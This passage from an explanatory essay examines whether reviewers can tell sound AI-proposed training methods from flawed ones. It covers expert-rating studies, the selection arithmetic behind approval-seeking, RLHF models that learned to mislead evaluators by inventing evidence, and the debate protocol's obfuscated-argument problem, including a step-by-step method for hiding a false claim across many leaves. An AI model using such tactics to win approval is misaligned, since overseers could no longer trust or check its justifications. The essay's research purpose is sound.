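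Another 58 experts reviewed the finished papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. They wrote 181 reviews and spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each. The average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, were:

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
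| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before anyone had tried the ideas, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones on every measure. Afterwards they scored lower, though with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further is much stronger. Their expected effectiveness dropped by 1.88 points, compared with 0.05 for the human ideas.

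Experts misjudged individual human ideas as well as AI ones, and the average for human ideas held steady only because the errors cancelled out. The correlation between an idea's effectiveness score before and after was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32. There is no sign that highly rated ideas were more likely to work, though groups this small leave wide margins of error, and noise in both sets of ratings weakens any correlation.

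The reviewers' comments help explain this. Reviewers reading a proposal often assumed the method would work and then rated how interesting that would be. They mostly raised missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and high running costs only after reading a finished paper. According to the researcher who tried to carry it out, one AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six AI proposals included evaluations by human judges, which looked impressive, but the researchers replaced these with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the main result.

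Ratings on a scale are an imprecise test of whether someone can tell a good method from a bad one, because reviewers may disagree about what a 6 means. Asking reviewers which of two methods worked better, when the answer is already known, avoids that problem.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts which of two methods had done better on most of a set of benchmarks. Both methods served the same purpose and came from published papers, and the experts read descriptions with every mention of results removed. The 45 pairs covered five topics in language processing. Five researchers judged each topic, 25 in all, and about two thirds had published on their topic. They spent an average of 9.1 minutes on each judgement and had to give a reason for it.

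The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The uncertainty with this sample size is about 15 points either way, so the result doesn't prove that experts have no skill. But a majority vote should be more accurate than its individual members. If each expert had been right 60% of the time and their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 31 pairs. Either the experts had less skill than that or they tended to make the same mistakes.

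Two other figures in the study are less encouraging than they look. The best expert on each topic averaged 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked these experts by their results on the same questions. If five people guess at nine pairs, the best of them will get about six right on average. The experts also agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

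Some of the experts' mistakes may have had a common cause. When the more mathematical method in a pair was worse, the mathematics often misled them. This would matter for a reviewer of the Anthropic agents' mini-papers, which grew more complicated as the runs went on. The experts' task was also close to reading a mini-paper, since neither the accounts they read nor the mini-papers contain results.

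The information needed for better predictions seems to exist. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The resulting system was right on 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. On 33 comparisons from the then unpublished projects of Si and colleagues' study, it was right 63.6% of the time. However, the system gives no reasons, and when Wen and colleagues trained it to reason before answering, its accuracy fell to 48%. Its predictions might help in deciding which methods to try first, but they can't establish whether a claim about mechanism is true.

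In a follow-up study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) sought both predictions and the reasons for them. They collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas and trained a small model that chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that also wrote out its reasoning chose correctly 71.35% of the time.

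It is less clear that the reasoning is right. Part of the training material came from GPT-5. Mule and colleagues kept its explanations if they ended in the correct choice, which happened for 1,369 of 2,125 pairs. Guessing would also produce the correct choice about half the time, so this filter can let through wrong explanations that end in the right choice. Mule and colleagues also say that explanations in this field often come from insights gained only after the results are in.

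### Whether experts agree on what is wrong

A prediction about an experiment can fail even when the reasoning behind it was good. A mathematical proof, however, is either valid or not, and in principle a reader can check it without running anything. So if experts can reliably judge any kind of written argument, they should be able to judge proofs.

Experts do well when they have a lot of help. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had five experts with competition experience grade 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7. Two or more experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Random scores would be that close 34% of the time. The experts had known solutions to compare with and a marking scheme for each problem, and they had practised together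 beforehand.

Nobody has a marking scheme for a new training method. Ma and colleagues tested six AI graders without a marking scheme, and all six gave scores that were too high on average. For OpenAI's o3, the typical error grew from 0.96 points with a known solution and a marking scheme to 1.68 with neither. They did not measure how their experts would have graded without a marking scheme.

Research mathematics is a closer comparison. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collected problems from working mathematicians, who then graded AI answers to their own problems from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution). Other mathematicians also graded the answers to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of graders. The two graders gave the same score in 56.2% of these comparisons. The paper reports a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.40, where 1 is perfect,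 which implies that graders would have agreed about 27% of the time by chance alone.

The graders also marked whether each answer had particular faults or merits. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the argument contained faulty logic. Agreement was 70.4% for calculation errors, 74.0% for conceptual errors and 74.4% for invented facts or references. These figures exclude cases where a grader was unsure.

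Two graders who answer a yes-or-no question at random, but say yes equally often, would agree at least 50% of the time, and more often when one answer is rare. If each flagged a random fifth of the answers, they would agree 68% of the time. So 66.7% agreement may reflect very little shared judgement. The graders also only had to say what kinds of error an answer contained, so they could both have ticked "incorrect logic" while objecting to different lines.

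The mathematicians agreed most on the final result, which some of them could compare with a known answer. A reviewer of a training method has a harder task, because there is no known answer to whether a successor will be safe. The reviewer must rely on the kind of judgement on which the mathematicians agreed least.

Schmitt and colleagues also report that a wrong answer often contained just one unjustified simplification or false claim, stated confidently and sometimes introduced as a well-known result. Different models sometimes took the same false shortcut independently, so they could seem to confirm one another. The researchers found no evidence that models knowingly hid these errors.

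### Facing a stronger author

None of these studies measured how well people judge an author who knows much more than they do. The closest evidence is from Schmitt and colleagues' comparison, where some of the second graders marked a solution wrong because it relied on a real, applicable theorem that they didn't know. Graders were also checking for invented theorems, and someone who doesn't know the literature can't tell an unfamiliar theorem from an invented one without looking it up. This problem will arise more often the more an AI knows that its reviewer doesn't, and it can lead the reviewer to reject a sound method or accept an unsound one.

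The time limits also matter, because people would presumably spend far longer than nine minutes, or even 52, on a method for training a very capable successor. More time should help them notice missing baselines and nonexistent datasets, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find every error. People read Adam's proof for years while it contained a lemma that fails for a single gradient of 0.1.

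Si and colleagues' result for AI ideas also comes from a 2024 model, and newer systems may write proposals that deserve their high ratings. The best methods from Anthropic's agents did outscore those of human researchers in 2026. The reviewers' weakness is less likely to have gone away, because their ratings also failed to pick out the successful human ideas. Planted errors, or training an author to win approval, could make it worse, but experts performed poorly in these studies without either.

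In the Adam case, finding the counterexample took insight, but checking it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Any reviewer who can follow them can tell that the theorem is false, however capable its author. A single exception is enough to refute the theorem because it makes an exact claim about every problem of a certain kind. "The model agrees because it seeks the user's approval" is not exact in this way, so someone first has to work out what would count as an exception, as Santurkar and colleagues did for another claim when they added noise to a normalized network.

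The three historical mistakes also did less harm than they might have. People used Adam and batch normalization because they could see networks training faster, and networks still trained faster after the explanations turned out to be wrong. Nobody can observe a successor's safety in this way, so a false explanation could remove the main reason for trusting the method.

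## Why choosing the most convincing proposal favours hidden errors

Suppose 1 in 20 of the training methods an AI proposes has a sound justification, and a reviewer passes 90% of the sound proposals and 10% of the unsound ones. This reviewer is much better than the experts in the studies above seem to have been. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 are sound, and 45 of those pass. But 95 of the 950 unsound proposals also pass, so only 45 of the 140 accepted proposals, about 32%, are sound.

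In general, if a share p of proposals is sound, and the reviewer passes a share s of the sound ones and a share u of the unsound ones, then

sound share of accepted proposals = ps / (ps + (1 − p)u).

The ratio s/u measures how much the review helps. Here it is 9, so the review turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 9 to 19. The same reviewer gets very different results depending on how common sound proposals are to begin with:

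| Sound among all proposals | Sound among accepted proposals |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 5 | 69% |
| 1 in 20 | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

Nobody knows which row of the table applies to methods for training a very capable successor. Sound proposals may be common for familiar faults and very rare for a problem that nobody has solved. The actual reviewer may also be worse than the one assumed in the table. If 1 proposal in 20 is sound and the reviewer passes 60% of the sound ones and 40% of the rest, only about 7% of the accepted proposals are sound.

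### Asking again until something passes

An AI can write proposals easily, so a developer whose first proposal fails will probably ask for another. If each one is a fresh attempt, the share of accepted proposals that are sound stays at 32%, but the developer is much more likely to end up with an unsound method. That chance is 9.5% after one submission, because the reviewer rejects most proposals. It rises to 68% if the developer continues until one passes, which takes about seven submissions on average. Even if none of the AI's proposals are sound, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten will pass.

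Resubmitting the same idea in new words can be worse. If every attempt gets a fresh, independent verdict, an unsound idea has a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts, and a sound one is almost certain to pass. The share of accepted ideas that are sound then falls to 7.5%. With unlimited attempts it returns to 5%, the same as with no review. A real reviewer would recognise some rejected ideas when they came back, but the author can also learn what to hide from the reasons given for a rejection.

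### Training the author on the verdicts

Training an AI on the reviewer's verdicts has a similar effect on everything it writes. Suppose training raises the pass rate for unsound proposals from 10% to 50% and changes nothing else. The reviewer now accepts 52% of proposals instead of 14%, which looks like progress, but the share of accepted proposals that are sound falls from 32% to 9%. Training might also teach the AI to write sound proposals more often, but they would have to rise from 5% to about 21% of all its proposals to bring that share back to 32%.

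*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this effect with small open models and grade-school mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote four answers to each problem, then judged them without seeing the correct answer. DPO, the same kind of preference training as in the sycophancy example, made accepted answers more likely than rejected ones. Zhou used the correct answers only to check the results, and switched off the model's extended reasoning so that it would make many mistakes.

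After two rounds of training, the judge passed 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In one run, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. By the formula above, about 28% of accepted answers were correct at the start and 21% at the end, so an accepted answer ended up hardly more likely to be correct than any other. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the pass rate barely moved and accuracy rose by 3 points. The judge's verdicts, not the training algorithm, had therefore caused the inflation.

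Requiring several judges to agree helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers like the one in the first example had to agree. If their mistakes were independent, 97% of the proposals they accepted would be sound. If they always made the same mistakes, only 32% would be, the same as with one reviewer. Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, and they accepted 44% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65% after it, although the model had trained against only one of them. When Zhou trained it against all three, it learned to satisfy them together, and a larger judge not used in training accepted 85% of its wrong answers, up from 56%.

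Selection can favour hidden errors even without any training. In a programming test, Zhou had a judge choose its favourite from up to 16 programs for each problem. With only one program to choose from, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of chosen programs that worked. With 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

Moderate selection doesn't always do harm. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, from OpenAI, reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could usually optimise about as strongly as picking the best of 60,000 answers before true quality began to fall. Zhou's results also depend on how often the author is wrong. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the author's accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and the gap shrank to between 9 and 13 points when the models reasoned at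 length and got 76% to 88% of problems right. With a Gemma model as both author and judge, only three of five training runs showed the inflation. If sound proposals are rare, proposing a successor's training method is more like the difficult problems, which the author often gets wrong.

Zhou found an effective remedy. The judge had accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers even when told to recompute the solution, but accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the model's. However, this judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own. On the programming test, the same rule slightly worsened the smallest judge's results, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A reviewer who could not have devised the training method is in the smallest judge's position. Two sound training methods can also differ, so a mismatch with the reviewer's own method would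 not show that the proposal is wrong. Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work might commit to a marking scheme before reading it, but leaves this for future research.

### When people are the judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar effect on people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well with a reward model that imitates human ratings. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

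After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but correctness barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 29.6% of the programs before training and 47.9% after. For the stories, that rate rose by about 24 points with each of two reward models. The story model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model's code became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

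Other researchers later examined the code and argued that the set-up had produced much of this result. In the story task, the reward model never received the story, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. The model being trained received only the opening, which in about 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When these researchers gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They reran only one of the two story experiments, did not retrain the programming model, and did not repeat the tests with people.

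Wen and colleagues stood by their conclusion and replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that people with little time can't check a long text either, and that nobody had prompted the language models to deceive human evaluators or rewarded them for doing so. Their critics accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that ordinary RLHF has an effect this large.

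The rerun shows that a model can learn to be right when it and its judge both have the relevant facts. It is weaker evidence about a reviewer facing a stronger AI. The critics gave the whole story to both the model and its judge, or kept most or all of it from both. They did not test the case where the model had read the story and the judge had not.

### Whether judging is easier than inventing

All of this matters less if reviewers can reject nearly all unsound proposals. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, has long been optimistic that they can. His essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) proposes building an AI system that helps people find better alignment techniques, instead of trying to solve alignment once and for all. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including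 alignment research. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example that people struggle to find every bug in a large body of code but can much more easily check a possible bug that a model points out.

The example works best for rejecting something, because a confirmed bug proves that the code is faulty. An empty bug list proves little unless the model that made it would have found any bugs that were there. To accept a justification, a reviewer needs to know that no serious flaw remains.

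In the discussion below Leike's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that selecting strategies that look promising to a reviewer also selects strategies that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. He said that recognising a good idea is much easier than having one in mathematics, physics and computer science, and he placed alignment somewhere between these fields and ones where the difference is smaller. Wentworth answered that those three fields have precise definitions of what they study and alignment does not. Christiano thought good definitions were also easier to recognise than to invent.

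Another participant tried to quantify the objection. Among all texts of 10,000 bits, there might be 2²⁰⁰ alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, of which 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then be correct about once in 10³⁰ tries. Making the proposals look even better would not improve those odds.

The numbers are invented, and no author picks at random from everything that would persuade a reader. The count doesn't determine p in the first calculation, because p depends on how the author comes up with proposals. The same participant similarly said that people trying to find the truth reach only a tiny fraction of the persuasive ideas, and that most of those are correct. But rewarding an AI only for approval doesn't favour correct ideas over other persuasive ones, so the count is most relevant to an AI trained that way.

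Christiano objected that the argument applies equally to people. Most of the persuasive texts a person could write are also false, yet a fair share of human research is useful. Wentworth replied that people can observe some of their own thinking and so have reason to trust the process behind a proposal as well as the result. An AI's thinking may be so unlike ours that inventing a readable line of reasoning is easier for it than following one. Another reply was that human proposals contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them for looking safe when they aren't. If so, a reviewer needs to know how the AI learned to write justifications.

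The participants also disagreed about how much extra time for checking would help. Someone asked whether the false ideas would survive a week's study by a researcher like Christiano. The participant who had made the count guessed that there would be 2³⁰⁰ persuasive ideas in a quick check during training, 2²⁰⁰ after Christiano had thought for a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. That would still leave about 10¹⁵ persuasive ideas for every correct one. Christiano agreed that fooling people is easier than doing good work when the check is short, but he expected good work to become the easier option quickly with long evaluations and well-informed critics. Neither of them offered measurements. Zhou's three judges are a reason for caution, because extra checking helps much less when every check misses the same errors.

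In another exchange, one commenter said that people too readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws, and asked how anyone would know when to stop looking for flaws and run the AI. The reply was that recognising a good cipher, or a good attack on one, is clearly easier than inventing it. The commenter answered that designing AES, a widely used cipher, may have taken a tenth of the effort that went into learning what makes a cipher good, and that even then nobody could prove it secure. Both claims can be true. Judging ciphers and attacks may be easy for a field that has spent decades learning how, but people have had far less practice judging methods for training a highly capable AI.

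Leike's position in the discussion was more cautious than his slogan. He doubted that people alone could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, and expected that telling good ones from bad would eventually become very difficult. He hoped that people with AI help would be better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He also noted that rejecting good proposals matters less than accepting bad ones, because more computing power can make up for the loss. For example, a strict reviewer who passes only 30% of sound proposals but just 1% of unsound ones raises the sound share of accepted proposals from 32% to 61%, though the search takes about 41 submissions for each acceptance instead of 7. But even if evaluating proposals is easier than producing them, it may still be too hard for anyone to achieve that 1% rate.

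Wentworth's later essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares people who commission alignment research to a client in a comic sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. He argues that the client's ignorance is the main obstacle. Hiring better experts doesn't remove it, and the client can't correct a failure they don't notice. He recommends that people learn more about the problem themselves. A commenter points out that if judging were no easier than inventing, someone who really had solved alignment could not convince anyone either. This is a good reason to think judging is easier, but not that it is much easier. People often succeed when they hire experts they can't fully assess, but in most of those cases they eventually see whether the work was any good.

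Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes work that people can check by experiment or formal proof from conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate because they must judge it mainly by argument. A justification for a training method usually contains both kinds, because extending results from a small model to a much stronger successor takes argument. One commenter on the essay adds that developers can ultimately judge progress in AI capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgement for alignment. Bowkis and colleagues expect such judgement to leave systematic, undetected errors.

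Leike returned to the question in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He reports that his team spent much of 2025 on supervising hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. He is still optimistic because he thinks people only need an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest, including aligning a superintelligence. He expects them to be able to read and understand that AI's work.

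This would keep the first author from being far ahead of its reviewers, and Leike notes that developers can measure progress in many areas of alignment. But the experts who failed to pick the better method were also reading work by people at about their own level, in their own field. A reader commenting below Leike's essay also argues that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model, or a few closely related models, may share the same errors of judgement. Those errors could then affect the proposals, the experiments and the reviews.

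## Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Leike's example of a model that points out bugs for people to confirm works only if someone can find the bug. But a false conclusion may rest on a long argument in which nobody, including its author, can say which step is wrong. Researchers ran into this problem, called an obfuscated argument, while testing a way for people to check AI systems that know more than they do.

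Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI agents argue for opposing answers in short statements while a person judges which agent was more truthful and useful. The judge doesn't have to follow either argument as a whole, because an honest debater can keep narrowing the dispute until it is small enough to check. Suppose one debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. The opponent objects, and the debater says that five of them are no greater than 10. The opponent objects again, and the debater says that two of those five are greater than 5. The judge now only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10, where 7 is the only prime, so the claim fails.

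### Debates about physics

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how two people who understood the physics stood in for very capable models, one honestly defending the right answer to a question and the other defending a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

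Free conversation did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater could dodge questions and draw attention away from weak points. The team introduced rounds to fix this. In each round, both debaters support their answers with two to four claims and object to each other's claims. One disputed claim then becomes the subject of the next round. The judge's verdict on the narrow claim in the last round decides the debate. Under these rules, if a debater can't show a flaw in an argument, the judge assumes the argument is correct.

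Many of the judges the team recruited online did badly, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then accepted only people who got all five questions right on a critical-reasoning test but missed at least one on an easy physics quiz. This left careful readers who would still find the real questions hard.

A problem with the new rules appeared when Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. Barnes was confident that without friction it must, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. The judge could perhaps have preferred the simpler perpetual motion argument, but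 the team wanted verdicts to depend on small claims, because judges are less likely to weigh two large arguments correctly in a subject they don't understand.

By December 2020 this had become the main obstacle. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples as trees, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each tree has the original question at the top and subquestions below it, all with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the subquestions are meant to support the dishonest answer above them. The flaw is either a dishonest answer that is obviously worse than the honest one, or a place where the lower answers don't support the higher one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way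 to find the flaw except by going over every question in the tree. At the early branches it was unclear even which half contained it.

### Splitting a false claim

A debater can build these arguments without knowing whether the answer is right. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each point the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered enough false assumptions to support the answer easily.

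Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Let F be a false claim, and let P ⇒ Q mean "if P, then Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false. The debater picks a proposition A that seems 50% likely to be true, and claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together these prove F. Because F is false, one of them must be false, but nobody knows which without knowing whether A is true. The debater next picks B and C, also about 50% likely, and uses B to support (1) and C to support (2):

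- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

These four claims are the leaves of the tree, the points where the splitting stops. Exactly one of them is false:

| A | B or C | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| False | B true | 1.1 |
| False | B false | 1.2 |
| True | C true | 2.1 |
| True | C false | 2.2 |

In the top row, for example, B is true and A is false, so B ⇒ A is false. That makes (1.2) true, because its "if" part is false. Both (2.1) and (2.2) are true because they end in A ⇒ F, which holds whenever A is false. Each row has a probability of one in four.

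The debater can keep splitting any claim P into Q ⇒ P and (Q ⇒ P) ⇒ P. If P is true, both parts are true, because P is the conclusion of both. If P is false, exactly one part is false, and Q determines which. Each round therefore doubles the number of leaves without adding a false one. After d rounds there are 2^d leaves, and each has a 1 in 2^d chance of being the false one. Ten rounds give 1,024 leaves, each 99.9% likely to be true. Even an honest opponent who is certain that F is false can say only that any given leaf is almost certainly true. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025), the opponent can do no better than guess at random which leaf is false.

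Numerical errors can be spread out in the same way. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who know the total count for a large range and can count small parts of it exactly, but can only estimate the counts for larger parts. Suppose the dishonest debater overstates the total by 16 and divides the excess evenly, so that each half is about 8 too high and each quarter about 4. The excess soon falls within the normal error of the estimates. By the time the parts are small enough to count exactly, there may be many more parts than errors, and the count for the part the debate has reached is probably correct.

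### A number with hidden factors

Barnes and Christiano give a less abstract example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody has published. The debaters disagree about whether the number is prime. The honest debater applies a primality test, which can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. To show that the test works, the debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that it implies any number that fails the test isn't prime.

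The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't always tell which part of a range contains the smaller factor. If they could, about 1,000 such answers would find it, since each answer halves the range, and the debaters can't factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can also complain that one of the two steps in the honest argument must be wrong and nobody can tell which.

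Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. If nobody has found a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. Judges could learn to reject arguments that depend on a search nobody can carry out.

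They expect the difference to be less obvious in practice, and point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years, such as the convergence proof for the Adam optimizer. Work on obfuscated arguments has had the same problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined one condition. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.

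### Knowing that an argument is wrong but not where

To a judge, a long honest argument looks almost the same as an obfuscated one. In both cases, one debater says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the conclusion, and the other says it is too high. The steps the judge checks are all correct in the honest argument and almost all correct in the obfuscated one.

The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. This fails if that claim is false, if the honest debater doesn't know whether it is true, or if the debater knows it only from experience the judge doesn't share. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay simple. That feeling may be reliable, but a judge who hasn't solved those problems can't check it.

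An expert can use knowledge from outside an argument to tell that its conclusion is false. In the debate about pipes, the impossibility of perpetual motion ruled out the dishonest conclusion without showing which step towards it was wrong. Experts also use concepts that let them reach an answer much faster than a layperson could follow. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer, but can much less often write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

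The same could be true of an AI. Barnes told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that a model may rely on a rule of thumb simply because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could claim that the rule did well on the first half of the training data and equally well on the second half, and let its opponent challenge either claim. But a model that learns efficiently would probably remember the rule but not where it had worked, so neither debater would know which half to challenge.

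### Arguments too long to write out

Debate had seemed able to settle questions whose arguments were far too long for anyone to read. Suppose an argument has 2^100 steps. An honest debater who always knows which half of the disputed part contains the error can lead the judge to a single step in 100 rounds. Irving and colleagues showed, in an idealised model, that this lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Judging answers directly covers only NP, the class in which a right answer has a proof short enough to check. Barnes and colleagues later extended the result to NEXP, a still larger class, by letting debaters question copies of their opponents from earlier in the debate.

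These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The team did not expect real debaters to have it, but hoped that a model's own concepts would still guide it to the half containing the flaw. With an obfuscated argument, the model has to guess from the first split. Barnes and Christiano concluded that their hope had been too optimistic, and that people can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with the computing power they actually have. In the formal model, this shrinks the problems debate can solve from PSPACE and NEXP to MA, the class of problems for which a checker who may use random choices can quickly verify a complete written proof of moderate length.

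*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay, explains the loss by separating the steps an AI can judge from those a person can judge. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each of them to a person takes another 1,000. The full explanation then has a million steps. If the opponent knows which of the AI's steps is wrong, the debaters need to explain only that one, and they write about 2,000 steps in all. If the opponent doesn't know, the debaters may have to explain every step, which takes as much writing as the full explanation.

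### Where the flaw stays findable

Obfuscation matters much less when an argument is short enough to write out in full. One reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write complete arguments in plain language at the start and then quote each other's weak passages. The reply was that this works and is close to how people would probably run debates in practice, but covers only arguments short enough to write down.

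A long argument can also be safe if its conclusion survives a few errors. For example, if the conclusion holds as long as most of 20 independent experiments are right, a dishonest author has to get many of them wrong, and a checker will soon find one. The formal-logic tree has no such margin, because every leaf must be true for the proof to hold.

The remaining possibility is that the argument matches how the AI thinks about the subject. An AI that would notice a flaw in its own reasoning could then notice the same flaw in the argument. But unless the judge has grounds to believe the AI would notice, its silence isn't evidence that the argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions don't have arguments short enough or robust enough to check in these ways.

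### A cure for sycophancy with nothing visibly wrong

The method in the counterfactual-rebuttal mini-paper from Chen and colleagues never checks the model's first answers. Suppose a much more capable AI repairs this. Its version trains a small model on matched conversations, in which the user offers real evidence in one and merely insists in the other. The AI concludes that a successor trained in the same way will change its answer for evidence and keep it under pressure. It supports this with the following tree:

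- The training teaches the small model to tell evidence from insistence.
  - The matched conversations differ only in whether the user offers evidence.
    - Both versions have the same tone and length.
    - The evidence is of a kind that the model can assess.
  - A model trained on them comes to rely on the evidence itself.
    - No simpler cue, such as a date or a quotation, separates the two versions.
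    - What the model learns on these subjects also applies to others.
- The successor will learn what the small model learned.
  - The successor gives in to users for the same reason.
    - Earlier training rewarded both models for agreeing.
    - The successor's greater ability gives it no new reason to agree.
  - The same training has the same effect on a stronger model.
    - The effect was steady across the model sizes tested.
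    - Nothing changes between the largest of those and the successor.

All of these claims are plausible, and a good researcher with a sound method might make any of them. Suppose a reviewer has seen many similar cures fail in long conversations and is convinced that this one will too. If exactly one of the eight lowest claims is false and the reviewer has no reason to suspect any in particular, each is 87.5% likely to be true. If the AI adds two more levels, supporting each claim with two others, there are 32 lowest claims and each is about 97% likely to be true. The reviewer can't tell the AI which claim is wrong, and neither could a reviewer who was mistaken about a sound method.

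In the physics debates, people built such arguments deliberately, but an AI could also produce one by mistake or because it was trained for approval. In any of these cases, the AI would be unable to say where the flaw is.

### Telling such arguments by their shape

Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments share the features that might lead reviewers to distrust arguments like this on sight. Both kinds are long, a single error can invalidate them, and they don't follow the reasoning that originally led to the conclusion. An honest debater who reached an answer by intuition has to replace the intuition with explicit steps, possibly many. One honest physics argument already had about 30 questions when less than half of it was written out. At the ends of its branches, the debaters' answers were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side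 with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

A reader suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The respondent agreed that this was the obvious next step, but warned that the reasons for suspicion are often hard to defend. Barnes gave Filan an example. In mechanics, Barnes might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics. So a judge may recognise an obfuscated argument in a familiar subject but miss one in an unfamiliar subject.

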